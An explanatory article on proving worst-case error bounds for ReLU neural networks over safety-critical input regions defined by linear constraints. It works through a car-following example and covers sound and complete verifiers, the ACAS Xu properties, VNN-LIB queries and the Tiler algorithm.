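# Guaranteed error bounds for learned models in safety-critical input regions defined by linear constraints

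## What does it mean to guarantee a model's behaviour in part of its input space?

A verified error bound is a proof that a learned model's output stays within a stated distance of the correct answer for every input in a chosen region. Engineers want such proofs mainly for safety-critical systems, such as cars and aircraft. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) defines these as systems whose failure can kill or seriously injure people, badly damage equipment or harm the environment. In these systems, some inputs are usually more dangerous to get wrong than others. A model that estimates how much room a car has to brake can be wrong by several metres on an empty road without consequence, but the same error close behind a lorry may cause a crash. It therefore makes sense to seek a proof for the critical region, the set of inputs where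 a mistake could do harm. When linear inequalities describe this region, software can often either prove the bound or find an input on which the model violates it.

### Learned models and ReLU networks

Unlike conventional software, whose rules are written by programmers, a learned model gets its rules from examples, and they are not in a form that people can read and check. Mathematically, the model is a function g that takes a list of numbers x and returns one or more numbers. Its makers start with a family of functions with adjustable parameters and a training set of inputs whose correct outputs they know. They adjust the parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct ones. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) gives the squared error summed over the training set as a common loss. A separate test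 set, not used in training, is used to estimate how the model performs on new inputs.

A neural network is a model built from layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result z through an activation function. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), so it leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. A ReLU network uses this function in all its hidden units, which are the units between the input and output layers.

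Most of the proofs depend on the geometry that ReLU gives the network. If we fix which units are on (positive output) and which are off (zero output), each max(0, z) becomes either z or 0, and the whole network becomes a single affine function, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The inputs that share an on/off pattern form a linear piece, and the network as a whole consists of such pieces, which meet without jumps. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of these pieces in the literature. In their example, a network with six hidden units, the count ranges from three to seven depending on the definition. The choice of definition does not affect an error bound, because the network computes the same function however we divide it.

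### Half-spaces, polyhedra and polytopes

A linear inequality a·x ≤ b, where a is a list of coefficients and b a number, divides the input space along a flat boundary. The points that satisfy the inequality, including those on the boundary, form a half-space. The boundary is a line when there are two inputs, a plane when there are three, and a hyperplane when there are more. A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy finitely many such inequalities. A polytope is a polyhedron of finite size, such as a triangle or a cube.

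Each linear piece of a ReLU network is a polyhedron. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) derives this from the fact that, within a fixed on/off pattern, every unit's pre-activation z is an affine function of the input, so each unit's on or off condition is a linear inequality. If the critical region is also a polyhedron, its intersections with the network's pieces are smaller polyhedra. An affine function on a bounded polyhedron, or polytope, reaches its largest and smallest values at corners. If the correct answer is also affine on each of the smaller polytopes, the worst error must therefore occur at one of their corners, and only finitely many inputs need to be checked.

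The number of on/off patterns in a network's hidden units is finite but can be very large. The ACAS Xu networks, a standard test case, issue turn advisories to aircraft on possible collision courses. Each has only 300 hidden units, which in principle allow 2^300 patterns. Most of these patterns cannot occur in a network with five inputs, but enough may remain that how to search them is a subject of its own.

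### The car-following example

In a hypothetical example, a car approaches the vehicle ahead of it, and the model receives the gap d (0 to 100 metres) and the closing speed v (0 to 30 metres per second). If neither vehicle changes speed, the time to collision is d/v. The critical region contains the inputs for which this time is two seconds or less, which is the linear constraint d ≤ 2v.

Together with the limits d ≥ 0 and v ≤ 30, this inequality defines a triangle with corners (d, v) at (0, 0), (0, 30) and (60, 30). The other two limits are redundant because every point in the triangle already satisfies them. The triangle is a polytope with an area of 900 m²/s, out of 3,000 m²/s for the full rectangle of inputs.

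Let s = 2v − d. The correct answer is the reference function f = max(0, s), the number of metres by which the gap falls short of two seconds' travel at the closing speed. The model is

g = max(0, s) − 0.1·max(0, s − 40).

This ReLU network has one hidden layer of two units and three linear pieces. It outputs 0 when s is at most 0, the correct value s when s is between 0 and 40, and 0.9s + 4, which is too low, when s exceeds 40. The error, |g − f|, is 0.1·max(0, s − 40).

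| Gap d (m) | Closing speed v (m/s) | s | Reference f (m) | Model g (m) | Error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 10 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| 0 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 58 | 2 |

The model errs only where s is above 40, a smaller triangle with corners (0, 20), (0, 30) and (20, 30) and an area of 100. The error is zero on the other eight ninths of the critical region. Inside the small triangle the error is affine, so its mean there is the mean of its three corner values, (0 + 2 + 0)/3, or two thirds of a metre. The mean over the whole critical region is therefore 0.67 × 100/900, about 0.074 metres. The worst error is 2 metres, 27 times that average. It occurs at the most dangerous point, d = 0 and v = 30, where the gap is gone and the closing speed is at its maximum. There the model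 underestimates the shortfall, predicting 58 metres instead of 60.

### Average error and worst-case error

The worst error of 2 metres cannot be inferred from the average error of 0.074 metres. If the faulty term in the model were 2·max(0, s − 59) instead of 0.1·max(0, s − 40), the worst error would still be 2 metres, but the average would fall by a factor of 400, to less than 0.0002 metres, because the fault would occupy only 1/3,600 of the triangle. A test on 1,000 points drawn uniformly at random from the triangle would miss the fault about three times in four, and would then give an average error of zero. Real test data could be even less likely to reveal the fault, since few recordings of ordinary driving contain a car closing at 30 metres per second on something it is about to touch.

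A test set measures a model's error at finitely many points, and the error can take any value between them unless something limits how fast it can change. Bemporad (2026) starts from this problem in developing the training method in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, writing that a low mean squared error "does not necessarily imply" a small worst-case error.

Trained networks show the same gap. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) fitted a network to a wavy function using 1,000 evenly distributed samples. The largest error was 0.19, nearly seventy times the average of 0.0028, even though the problem had only one input and plentiful data. In an industrial case, *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (2020) reports that a conventionally trained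 network had a relative test error of 2.7%, but the best available guarantee under sensor noise was 17.78%.

Adding more data is a poor way to guarantee a small error everywhere. Berner et al. proved that any method that learns ReLU networks from point samples alone needs exponentially more samples as the number of inputs grows to give such a guarantee, however the sample points are chosen. For 15 inputs, seven layers, weights of size at most 2 and an accuracy of 1/1024, the number of samples exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. If a small average error is enough, the number grows only polynomially. The theorem applies when the learner has only sampled values of the target function and little other information about it. A verifier, the software that produces the proofs, has the finished network's weights and, for an error bound, some explicit description of the correct answer,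 so it can analyse whole regions at once.

### The form of the guarantee

Write P for the critical region, f for the reference function, g for the model and ε for the permitted error. The guarantee then takes the form

for every x in P, |g(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε.

Equivalently, the maximum of |g(x) − f(x)| over P is at most ε. In the car-following example, the guarantee holds exactly when ε is at least 2. A guarantee of this kind covers only inputs in P. Within P, a rare input counts as much as a common one, because the guarantee involves no probability and no assumption about how often each input occurs.

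The absolute value treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but safety sometimes requires distinguishing between them. Bemporad also computes a separate limit for each. In the example, the limits would be 0 metres for overstating the shortfall and 2 metres for understating it, and only understating it could lead a car to brake too late. If the model has several outputs, a measure of distance between two lists of numbers replaces the absolute value.

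Verification researchers usually phrase such statements as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) sets out this format. An input that satisfies the precondition but violates the postcondition is a counterexample, as the point d = 0, v = 30 is in the car-following case with ε = 1. The postcondition need not mention a reference function. For example, one of the ACAS Xu properties in the book states that if an intruding aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and slow, and one's own aircraft is fast, the network's score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500. (The network recommends the action with the lowest score.) Proving this property gives an output bound, which is a proved limit on the model's output alone. An error bound also requires someone to supply the reference function f.

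Some learned models have a reference against which their error can be bounded. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses a ReLU network to imitate a controller that normally chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem, which is slow. The reference is the original controller, adjusted to keep its commands within a set of allowed values, and the method proves an upper limit on the gap between the network and this reference over a polyhedral region. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes an annual competition for verifiers whose tasks also include error bounds. In one set of problems, verifiers check, region by region, whether the output of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft stays within a fixed margin of a simple linear formula.

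### Sound and complete verifiers

A proof is only as reliable as the verifier, the program that produced it. A verifier can report that a property is true, that it is false, or that the result is inconclusive. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the two standard criteria for verifiers. A verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property to be true.

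Soundness is the property that safety requires. A program that samples many inputs, finds no error above 2 metres and reports 2 metres as the bound may well be right, but it is unsound because an input it didn't sample could produce a larger error. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, works in roughly this way, and its developer describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". Ladner and colleagues reflect the stakes in their scoring, awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one. Verifiers have bugs like other software, so the competition includes problems designed to expose them. Some contain counterexamples that are hard to find with the usual search methods, and others encode logic puzzles whose answers the organisers already know.

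Incompleteness is a milder fault. A sound but incomplete verifier typically computes a bound that is valid but loose. If the bound is too loose to settle the question, the verifier ends in what *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining networks' decisions, calls a "don't know" state. In the car-following example, f ranges from 0 to 60 metres over the critical region and g from 0 to 58. A verifier that used only these ranges, ignoring that f and g rise together, could prove an error bound of 60 metres at best. That bound would be correct, but too loose for anyone who needed one of about 2 metres.

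Complete verifiers avoid this by refining their answer until the question is settled, which can take impractically long. Ladner and colleagues include figures for α,β-CROWN, the winning tool of 2026, on six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, it left 2,994 of 60,000 questions unsettled.

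## How is a safety-critical region written as linear constraints?

Engineers usually write the linear constraints that define a critical region as one expression, Ax ≤ b. Here x is the list of input values, A is a matrix (a table of numbers) with one row for each constraint, and b is a list with one limit for each row. To test whether an input lies in the region, we multiply each number in a row by the matching input value and add up the results. The input is in the region if every row's sum is less than or equal to that row's limit.

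In the car-following example, x = (d, v) and three constraints define the triangle. We rearrange each constraint to put the inputs on the left of a ≤ sign. For d ≥ 0, this means multiplying both sides by −1.

| Constraint | Coefficient of d | Coefficient of v | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| d ≤ 2v | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| d ≥ 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| v ≤ 30 | 0 | 1 | 30 |

The two middle columns are A and the last is b. For a car 50 metres behind another and closing at 20 metres per second, the top row gives 50 − 40 = 10, which is more than 0, so the input is outside the region. At a gap of 30 metres and the same closing speed, the row gives −10, and the input is inside.

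Each row describes a half-space, and the region is where all the half-spaces overlap. Adding a row can therefore shrink the region but never enlarge it. An equality such as v = 20 takes two rows, v ≤ 20 and −v ≤ −20. Every region of this form is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Hazards do not always have convex shapes, which accounts for much of the work of describing them.

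### Ranges and relations between inputs

The simplest critical region is a box, which sets a range for each input separately. Each row of A then has one non-zero coefficient, and a model with n inputs needs at most 2n rows. Boxes are easy to write and read, but they cannot express a limit on one input that depends on another. For example, a gap of 30 metres is dangerous at a closing speed of 25 metres per second but harmless at 2. The constraint d ≤ 2v, where d is the gap and v is the closing speed, can express this because its row has two non-zero coefficients.

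When the danger depends on a relation between inputs, representing the region as a box can make a true claim look false. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the model's output is at least 10 metres whenever the cars are within one second of colliding and closing at 10 metres per second or more. The region is d ≤ v, with d ≥ 0 and v between 10 and 30. The claim is true because s = 2v − d is at least v throughout this region, and v is at least 10. The smallest box containing the region lets d run from 0 to 30 and v from 10 to 30. It includes the point d = 30, v = 10, where a collision is three seconds away and the model correctly outputs 0. A verifier working on the box would return that point as a counterexample.

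The share of a bounding box that lies outside the region can grow quickly with the number of inputs. For example, the region where n non-negative inputs add up to at most 1 fills half of the smallest box around it when n = 2, but only 1/120 when n = 5.

### Regions made of several pieces

Some critical regions combine conditions with "or". For example, an engineer might call an input critical if a collision is at most two seconds away or if the gap is at most 5 metres, whatever the speed. This region is not convex, because it contains the points (60, 30) and (5, 0) but not their midpoint, (32.5, 15), where the gap is more than 5 metres and the time to collision is just over two seconds. So no single system Ax ≤ b can describe the region exactly, but a union of two polytopes can, with one polytope for each condition.

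A verifier can check the members of a union one at a time, because a statement holds for every input in the union exactly when it holds for every input in each member. The worst error over the union is the largest of the members' worst errors. Overlaps between members cause some repeated work but don't change the result. The checks can run on separate computers, and one counterexample in any member refutes the whole claim. The annual verification competition relies on this structure. According to Ladner and colleagues, its problems can join several groups of constraints with "or", on the inputs as well as the outputs.

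### Why a single half-space is usually too large

The inequality d ≤ 2v comes from the hazard itself, but it is not enough to define the region. It describes a half-space that extends forever. This half-space includes closing speeds of 1,000 metres per second, as well as negative gaps, which have no physical meaning.

No ε can bound the model's error there, because the error keeps growing with speed. At d = 0 the error is 0.1 × (2v − 40), or 0.2v − 4, once v exceeds 20. This is 2 metres at a closing speed of 30 and 196 metres at 1,000. Adding d ≥ 0 does not limit the speed, so the worst error is finite only with the cap v ≤ 30.

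An unbounded region does not always lead to an unbounded error. The model is exactly right everywhere in the strip where 2v − d lies between 0 and 40, even though the strip is unbounded. If the reference function is affine on one of the model's linear pieces, the signed error g − f is affine there too. This error has a finite maximum on the piece exactly when it does not increase in any direction in which the piece is unbounded. Few trained models are likely to meet this condition far from their data, so engineers add physical ranges, such as the reach of a sensor or the top speed of a vehicle.

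*Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (Antal, Ábrahám and Masara, 2025) extended a verification method based on star sets to handle unbounded regions. A star set stores a centre, a list of directions and a polyhedron of coefficients, and each choice of coefficients gives one point. Passing a region through a network takes little computation in this form, because a layer's weights change the centre and the directions but not the polyhedron, and cutting the set with a half-space adds one row to the polyhedron's constraints.

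The method has an exact form and a faster, approximate one. The exact form cuts the set wherever a ReLU unit switches on or off. Antal and colleagues found that it works unchanged on unbounded sets, because a half-space can cut these just as it cuts bounded ones. The approximate form avoids the cuts by enclosing the graph of max(0, z) in a triangle whose top edge runs from the smallest possible value of z to the largest. This edge has no end point if z has no largest value, so Antal and colleagues derived separate enclosures for units whose inputs lack a lower limit, an upper limit or both. If the input is at least l (a negative number) and has no upper limit, the top edge follows the line z − l indefinitely.

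These enclosures remove a technical obstacle, but they cannot produce a finite bound where none exists. For the car-following model without a speed cap, a sound verifier could only report that there is no finite bound.

### Covering a curved hazard

Many physical limits are curved. Suppose the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed and the car behind brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car behind needs v²/(2 × 5), or v²/10, metres to lose a closing speed of v, so a region based on stopping distance would be d ≤ v²/10, with v up to 30. The choice of rule matters because the two rules agree only at 0 and 20 metres per second. At 30, the two-second rule treats gaps of up to 60 metres as critical, but the car needs 90 metres to stop closing.

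No linear constraint matches this curve, so the engineer has to cover the region with polyhedra. The region includes the points (0, 0) and (90, 30), so any convex region that covers it must also contain the line segment between them, d = 3v. The best cover with one polyhedron is therefore d ≤ 3v, d ≥ 0 and v ≤ 30. Splitting the speed range at 15 metres per second gives a closer fit, with d ≤ 1.5v below the split and d ≤ 4.5v − 45 above it.

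| Closing speed v (m/s) | True limit v²/10 (m) | One-piece cover (m) | Two-piece cover (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| 15 | 22.5 | 45 | 22.5 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 45 |
| 25 | 62.5 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 30 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The true region has an area of 900 m²/s. The one-piece cover has an area of 1,350 m²/s, which is 50% larger, while the two-piece cover is 12.5% larger than the true region. With n slices of equal width, the greatest excess at any speed is 22.5/n² metres, so ten slices reduce it to about 23 centimetres. However, the verifier has to solve a separate problem for each slice, and the number of pieces multiplies if the boundary curves in several inputs. Ten slices along each of four inputs would make 10,000 pieces.

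The cover must contain the whole hazard, even if it also includes some safe states. A bound proved over the cover holds at every point inside it, but any part of the hazard outside the cover goes unchecked. For example, the line d = 4v − 40 touches the curve at v = 20 metres per second and fits it well nearby, but lies below it everywhere else. At v = 10, a cover bounded above by this line would include only d = 0, so the proof would miss every gap between 0 and 10 metres, all of them too short to stop in. Extending the cover beyond the hazard also gives some protection against noisy measurements near the boundary.

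A cover that extends beyond the hazard can also cause problems, because the verifier may find a violation in the added space. At v = 10 the one-piece cover includes a gap of 25 metres, although the car can stop in 10. If the verifier returned this point as a counterexample, the engineer could check it against v²/10, see that it lies outside the hazard and split the cover more finely there. Polyhedra that replace a curved set of permitted outputs must instead fit inside that set, or the verifier could approve a forbidden output.

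### The ACAS Xu properties

The best-known critical regions in this field belong to ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The designers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulation could not rule out faults between the tested points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore wrote ten properties for the networks and tried to prove them with a new verifier of the same name.

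The system uses seven quantities. Two of them, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation and the previous advice, select one of the 45 networks. The other five are that network's inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to one's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to one's own, in radians
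- v_own, one's own speed, in feet per second
- v_int, the intruder's speed, in feet per second

The network scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It recommends the one with the lowest score. Four of the ten properties show the range of regions and results.

| Property | Critical region | Required output | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
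| 1 | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks; 4 ran out of time |
| 3 | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| 6 | 12,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 62,000; 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π or −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.7; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | "Clear of conflict" has the lowest score | Proved for the one network tested |
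| 8 | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; both speeds from 600 to 1,200 | "Weak left" or "clear of conflict" has the lowest score | Counterexample found for the one network tested |

The three constraints of property 1, the earlier example of an output bound, set no upper limit on ρ or v_own, so the region is finite only when we add the network's operating ranges. Property 7, another of the ten, allows distances up to 60,760 feet and both speeds up to 1,200 feet per second, with one's own speed at least 100. Within those ranges, property 1 covers about one five-thousandth of the input space. Reluplex still took about 110 hours of computing to prove property 1 across the 41 networks.

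All ten properties use only ranges on single inputs, and property 6 needs a union of two boxes because it excludes intruders roughly straight ahead. Such ranges are easy to state but leave gaps. In property 3, two aircraft at most 1,800 feet apart fly almost head-on at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second, so they would meet in less than a second. Two aircraft flying almost head-on at 500 feet per second each, 900 feet apart, would also meet in less than a second, but they fall outside the box. A relational constraint such as ρ ≤ v_own + v_int would cover both cases.

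A property can also rule out acceptable behaviour. Property 2 uses the same region as property 1 and requires that "clear of conflict" never have the highest, and therefore worst, score. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks tested, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8, by contrast, showed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, which the team planned to correct by retraining.

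The best verifiers now handle the same properties routinely. The 2026 competition included 186 problems based on them, each with a 116-second limit, and three tools settled them all. Ladner and colleagues list 139 as proved and 47 as refuted.

### VNN-LIB, a common language for the question

Comparing verifiers requires a common format for the problem, usually VNN-LIB, a language for describing an input region and a condition on the network's output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes VNN-LIB as a subset of the linear arithmetic in SMT-LIB, an older language for general-purpose logic solvers. The network is stored in a separate file, normally in ONNX format.

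A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample to the property being checked. It lists the constraints of the critical region and the negation of the desired output condition, and the verifier looks for an input that satisfies them all. If it finds one, the property is false. If it proves that none exists, the query is "unsatisfiable" and the property is true.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes serious faults in version 1.0, which became widely used despite them. That version had no formal grammar, so different tools accepted incompatible variants. It also had no precise definition of what a query meant, so no one could prove that a tool interpreted queries correctly. Users could not specify whether the verifier should calculate with exact real numbers or with the rounded numbers that computers use. A query could refer to only one network, with one input list and one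 output list.

It is less clear whether version 1.0 could express a relation such as d ≤ 2v. Ladner and colleagues say it lacked linear arithmetic constraints, but Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0. They may disagree because version 1.0 had no grammar, so what a user could write depended on the tool that read it.

Users worked around the limits by altering the network. In the competition's aircraft-taxiing problems, the permitted output depends on the input. Version 1.0 could not express this, so the designers added a connection that copied the inputs to the output, followed by an extra linear layer to compare them. Others merged several networks into one. Roy and colleagues object that the verifier then checks a different file from the one in use.

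Version 2.0 has a formal grammar, explicit number types and a mathematical definition of every query, which its designers checked for consistency with the proof assistant Agda. A query can now involve several networks, or the same network applied to several inputs, so users can check, for instance, whether raising one input value can ever lower the output. A query can also refer to values in a network's inner layers.

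For the car-following example, a query for an error above 2 metres looks like this, after an opening line that gives the version number:

```
(declare-network shortfall
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 30.0))
(assert (<= X[0] (* 2.0 X[1])))

(assert (or
  (> (+ Y[0] X[0]) (+ (* 2.0 X[1]) 2.0))
  (< (+ Y[0] X[0]) (- (* 2.0 X[1]) 2.0))))
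```

`X[0]` is the gap d, `X[1]` is the closing speed v and `Y[0]` is the model's output g. Operators come before the quantities they act on, so `(* 2.0 X[1])` means 2v. The three single-line assertions are the rows of Ax ≤ b. The last assertion covers errors in both directions. The reference function equals 2v − d everywhere in the triangle, so an overestimate of more than 2 metres means g > 2v − d + 2, which rearranges to g + d > 2v + 2. The other line describes an underestimate in the same way. The word `real` permits the verifier to ignore rounding in the deployed network.

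This query is unsatisfiable, which proves the bound of 2 metres. If we replace the final 2.0 in each of the last two lines with 1.0, the point d = 0, v = 30 satisfies the query, because 58 + 0 is less than 60 − 1. In the 2026 competition, such a point had to meet the input constraints exactly. Earlier competitions accepted points slightly outside the region. This in effect enlarged the region, and two contradictory answers could both count as correct.

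Version 2.0 also lets users multiply inputs together, so they could write the curved region d ≤ v²/10 directly. But few verifiers support non-linear constraints, according to *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024). With most tools, the engineer still has to cover the region with polyhedra.

The competition has adopted the new version quickly. In 2026, every problem set in its main track came with a version 2.0 file, and four sets in the second track came only in version 2.0. If a file contained a construct that a tool did not support, the tool used the older file where one existed. The organisers aim to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

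Both versions require the user to state the region in terms of the network's own inputs, which are often not the quantities engineers think in. If the car-following network took d/100 and v/30 as inputs, so that both ran from 0 to 1, the constraint d ≤ 2v would become x₀ ≤ 0.6x₁. A change of units like this turns one polyhedron into another, but a non-linear conversion can make a flat boundary curved. Daggitt and colleagues wrote a program that does the conversion by solving for the engineer's quantities in terms of the network's inputs. In their tests, its running time grew in proportion to the number of inputs. Automating the conversion removes a source of error that a verifier cannot detect, because a mistake there leads to a valid proof about the wrong region.

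## What is the model's error measured against?

An output bound needs no reference function, so a useless model can satisfy it. For example, a network that gave every piece of advice a score of zero would satisfy the ACAS Xu property that caps the score for "clear of conflict" at 1,500. In the car-following example, a model that always outputs 0 satisfies the bound "at most 60 metres" but is wrong by 60 metres at the most dangerous point.

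We can turn an output bound into an error bound if we also know the range of the correct answers. If the model's outputs and the correct answers all lie between l and u throughout the region, the error is at most u − l. More generally, if the correct answers lie between l and u and the outputs between l′ and u′, the error is at most the larger of u′ − l and u − l′. Over the whole car-following triangle, this gives the earlier, loose bound of 60 metres.

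The same subtraction gives a much tighter bound on small pieces. Cut the triangle into strips in which s = 2v − d varies by 10. In the worst strip, s and the correct answers both range from 50 to 60 and the outputs range from 49 to 58, so the error is at most 60 − 49 = 11 metres. Strips of width 1 give a bound of 2.9 metres, and strips of width 0.1 give 2.09. The bound approaches the true worst error of 2 metres but never reaches it, because the subtraction doesn't account for how f and g vary together inside a strip.

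Some safety questions require only bounds on the model's outputs. Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, used verifiers to bound a network's outputs, then calculated every way an encounter between two aircraft could unfold under the network's advice, assuming limits on how the aircraft can move. This calculation shows directly whether the aircraft can collide, so the network's scores don't need to match those of the table it replaces.

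### Kinds of reference function

The simplest reference is a known formula. If the formula is piecewise affine, like max(0, 2v − d), a verifier can handle it together with a ReLU network. A curved formula must first be enclosed between piecewise affine bounds.

A table gives correct answers only at its entries, so the engineer must also specify how to fill the gaps, for instance by interpolation. Any error in the table adds to the model's error, so a model within 2 metres of a table that is itself within 1 metre of the truth is within 3 metres of the truth. Engineers can also compare the outcomes of using the network and the table. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) estimates the probability of a near mid-air collision with each and reports similar results, slightly higher for the network. The network's figure is a guaranteed upper limit, so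 part of the difference may be overestimation.

The reference can also be the solution of an optimisation problem, as it was for the controller that a ReLU network imitated in the first section. Commonly, the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear. The best action is then a piecewise affine function of the input, as is the network's output, so the worst error again lies at a corner of a polytope.

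A physical law usually restricts the output without fully determining it. In the car-following example, the law is that the shortfall cannot decrease as the closing speed rises. The model g obeys this law everywhere and is still wrong by up to 2 metres. Similarly, *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) starts from a symbolic model of highway driving that is proved to avoid collisions, and examines what this implies for a neural controller. Such a safety model can separate safe actions from unsafe ones without specifying a single correct action.

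Even when a law determines the answer, a small violation of the law can correspond to a large error. For example, the time to collision t must satisfy v·t = d, where v is the closing speed and d is the distance. If a model's estimate of t satisfies this equation to within 1 metre, its error is at most 1/v seconds, which is 1/30 of a second at 30 metres per second but 10 seconds at 0.1 metres per second.

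Often the only reference is a finite set of labelled examples. A simulator whose code the verifier cannot analyse can label as many new inputs as time allows, but it still provides only labelled examples. These alone do not imply any error bound over a region, so the engineer must add an assumption about the reference, such as a limit on how fast it can change. Novello takes this route, using networks with a limited rate of change to bound the largest absolute error. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* makes a related point about robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input cause only small changes in the output. This requirement covers inputs outside the data set, so a network cannot learn it from data alone and someone has to specify it.

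### Inputs with no correct answer

Models that read images or other sensor data pose a further problem, because most of their possible inputs have no correct output. A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take 256^1024 forms, a number with 2,467 digits. Almost all of these images look like static. A network that estimates a camera's position on a road has no correct output for an image that shows no road.

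*Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) defines the correct answer for an image by specifying the situations that images can come from. The specification consists of a state space, which is the set of situations in which the network should work, and an observation process, which gives the inputs that each state can produce. An input is feasible if at least one state can produce it. (A later version of the paper calls feasible inputs "target" inputs.) The correct answer is a property of the state, so every feasible input has one.

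A feasible input can have several correct answers if different states produce it. Yang and Rinard define the error at such an input as the distance from the network's output to the farthest of these answers. If two camera positions 4 metres apart produce the same image, any network given only that image has an error of at least 2 metres.

This approach also lets engineers keep the critical region simple. The feasible images of a road form a curved surface in a space of 1,024 dimensions, one for each pixel, and describing that surface with linear inequalities on pixel values would be impractical. The states that produce the images, however, may be describable by a box over just two inputs.

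Earlier work on perception networks mostly verified robustness around individual labelled images. Yang and Rinard object that a stable output can still be wrong, and that only the image at the centre of each neighbourhood has a label.

### Tiler

Yang and Rinard's algorithm, Tiler, applies the subtraction rule to small pieces of the state space. It has five steps:

1. Divide the state space into tiles that together cover all of it.
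2. For each tile, find limits l and u on the correct answers.
3. Compute a box that contains every input the tile's states can produce. For an image, the box is a range of brightness for each pixel.
4. Use a verifier to find limits l′ and u′ on the network's output over that box.
5. Take the larger of u′ − l and u − l′ as the tile's error bound.

Suppose a tile covers camera offsets from 10.0 to 10.1 and the network's outputs over its box lie between 9.7 and 10.6. The error bound is then 0.6, the larger of 10.6 − 10.0 = 0.6 and 10.1 − 9.7 = 0.4. The largest bound over all the tiles holds for every feasible input. The limits in steps 2 to 4 may be too wide, but if any are too narrow, the result is unsound.

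In the main experiment, a camera looks along an idealised straight road. The state is the camera's sideways offset from the centreline, between −40 and 40 units of about 5 centimetres each, and its viewing angle, between −60° and 60°. The network estimates both from a 32-by-32 image. It has two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image, and a layer of 100 neurons, all using ReLU. Yang and Rinard trained it on 130,000 generated images.

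For step 3, they traced a ray from each pixel to the scene and found how far its end point could move as the camera moved within a tile. The colours along that stretch of road gave the pixel's range. Each of the 960,000 tiles measured 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees and required four optimisation problems. The computation took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

| | Offset (units) | Angle (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
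| Range of states | 80 | 120 |
| Proved error bound | 12.66 | 7.13 |
| Largest error found by sampling | 9.12 | 4.08 |
| Bound that holds for 99% of states | 2.65 | 3.69 |

An offset error of 12.66 units is about 63 centimetres, and the road's side line is 2.5 metres from its centreline. The true worst error is between 9.12 and 12.66 units, so the network makes large errors for some states, and even a better verifier could not bring the bound below 9.12. For 99% of the states, however, the bound on the offset error is about 13 centimetres. Tiler shows where the error may be large, so an engineer can check whether those regions overlap with the dangerous ones.

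Part of the gap between the proved and sampled errors comes from the subtraction, which gives even a perfect network an error bound equal to the tile's width. The rest comes mainly from the boxes, which contain images that no camera position could produce. Smaller tiles reduce both effects but increase the number of problems to solve. Larger tiles can also be slow to verify, because more ReLU units can be either on or off within each tile.

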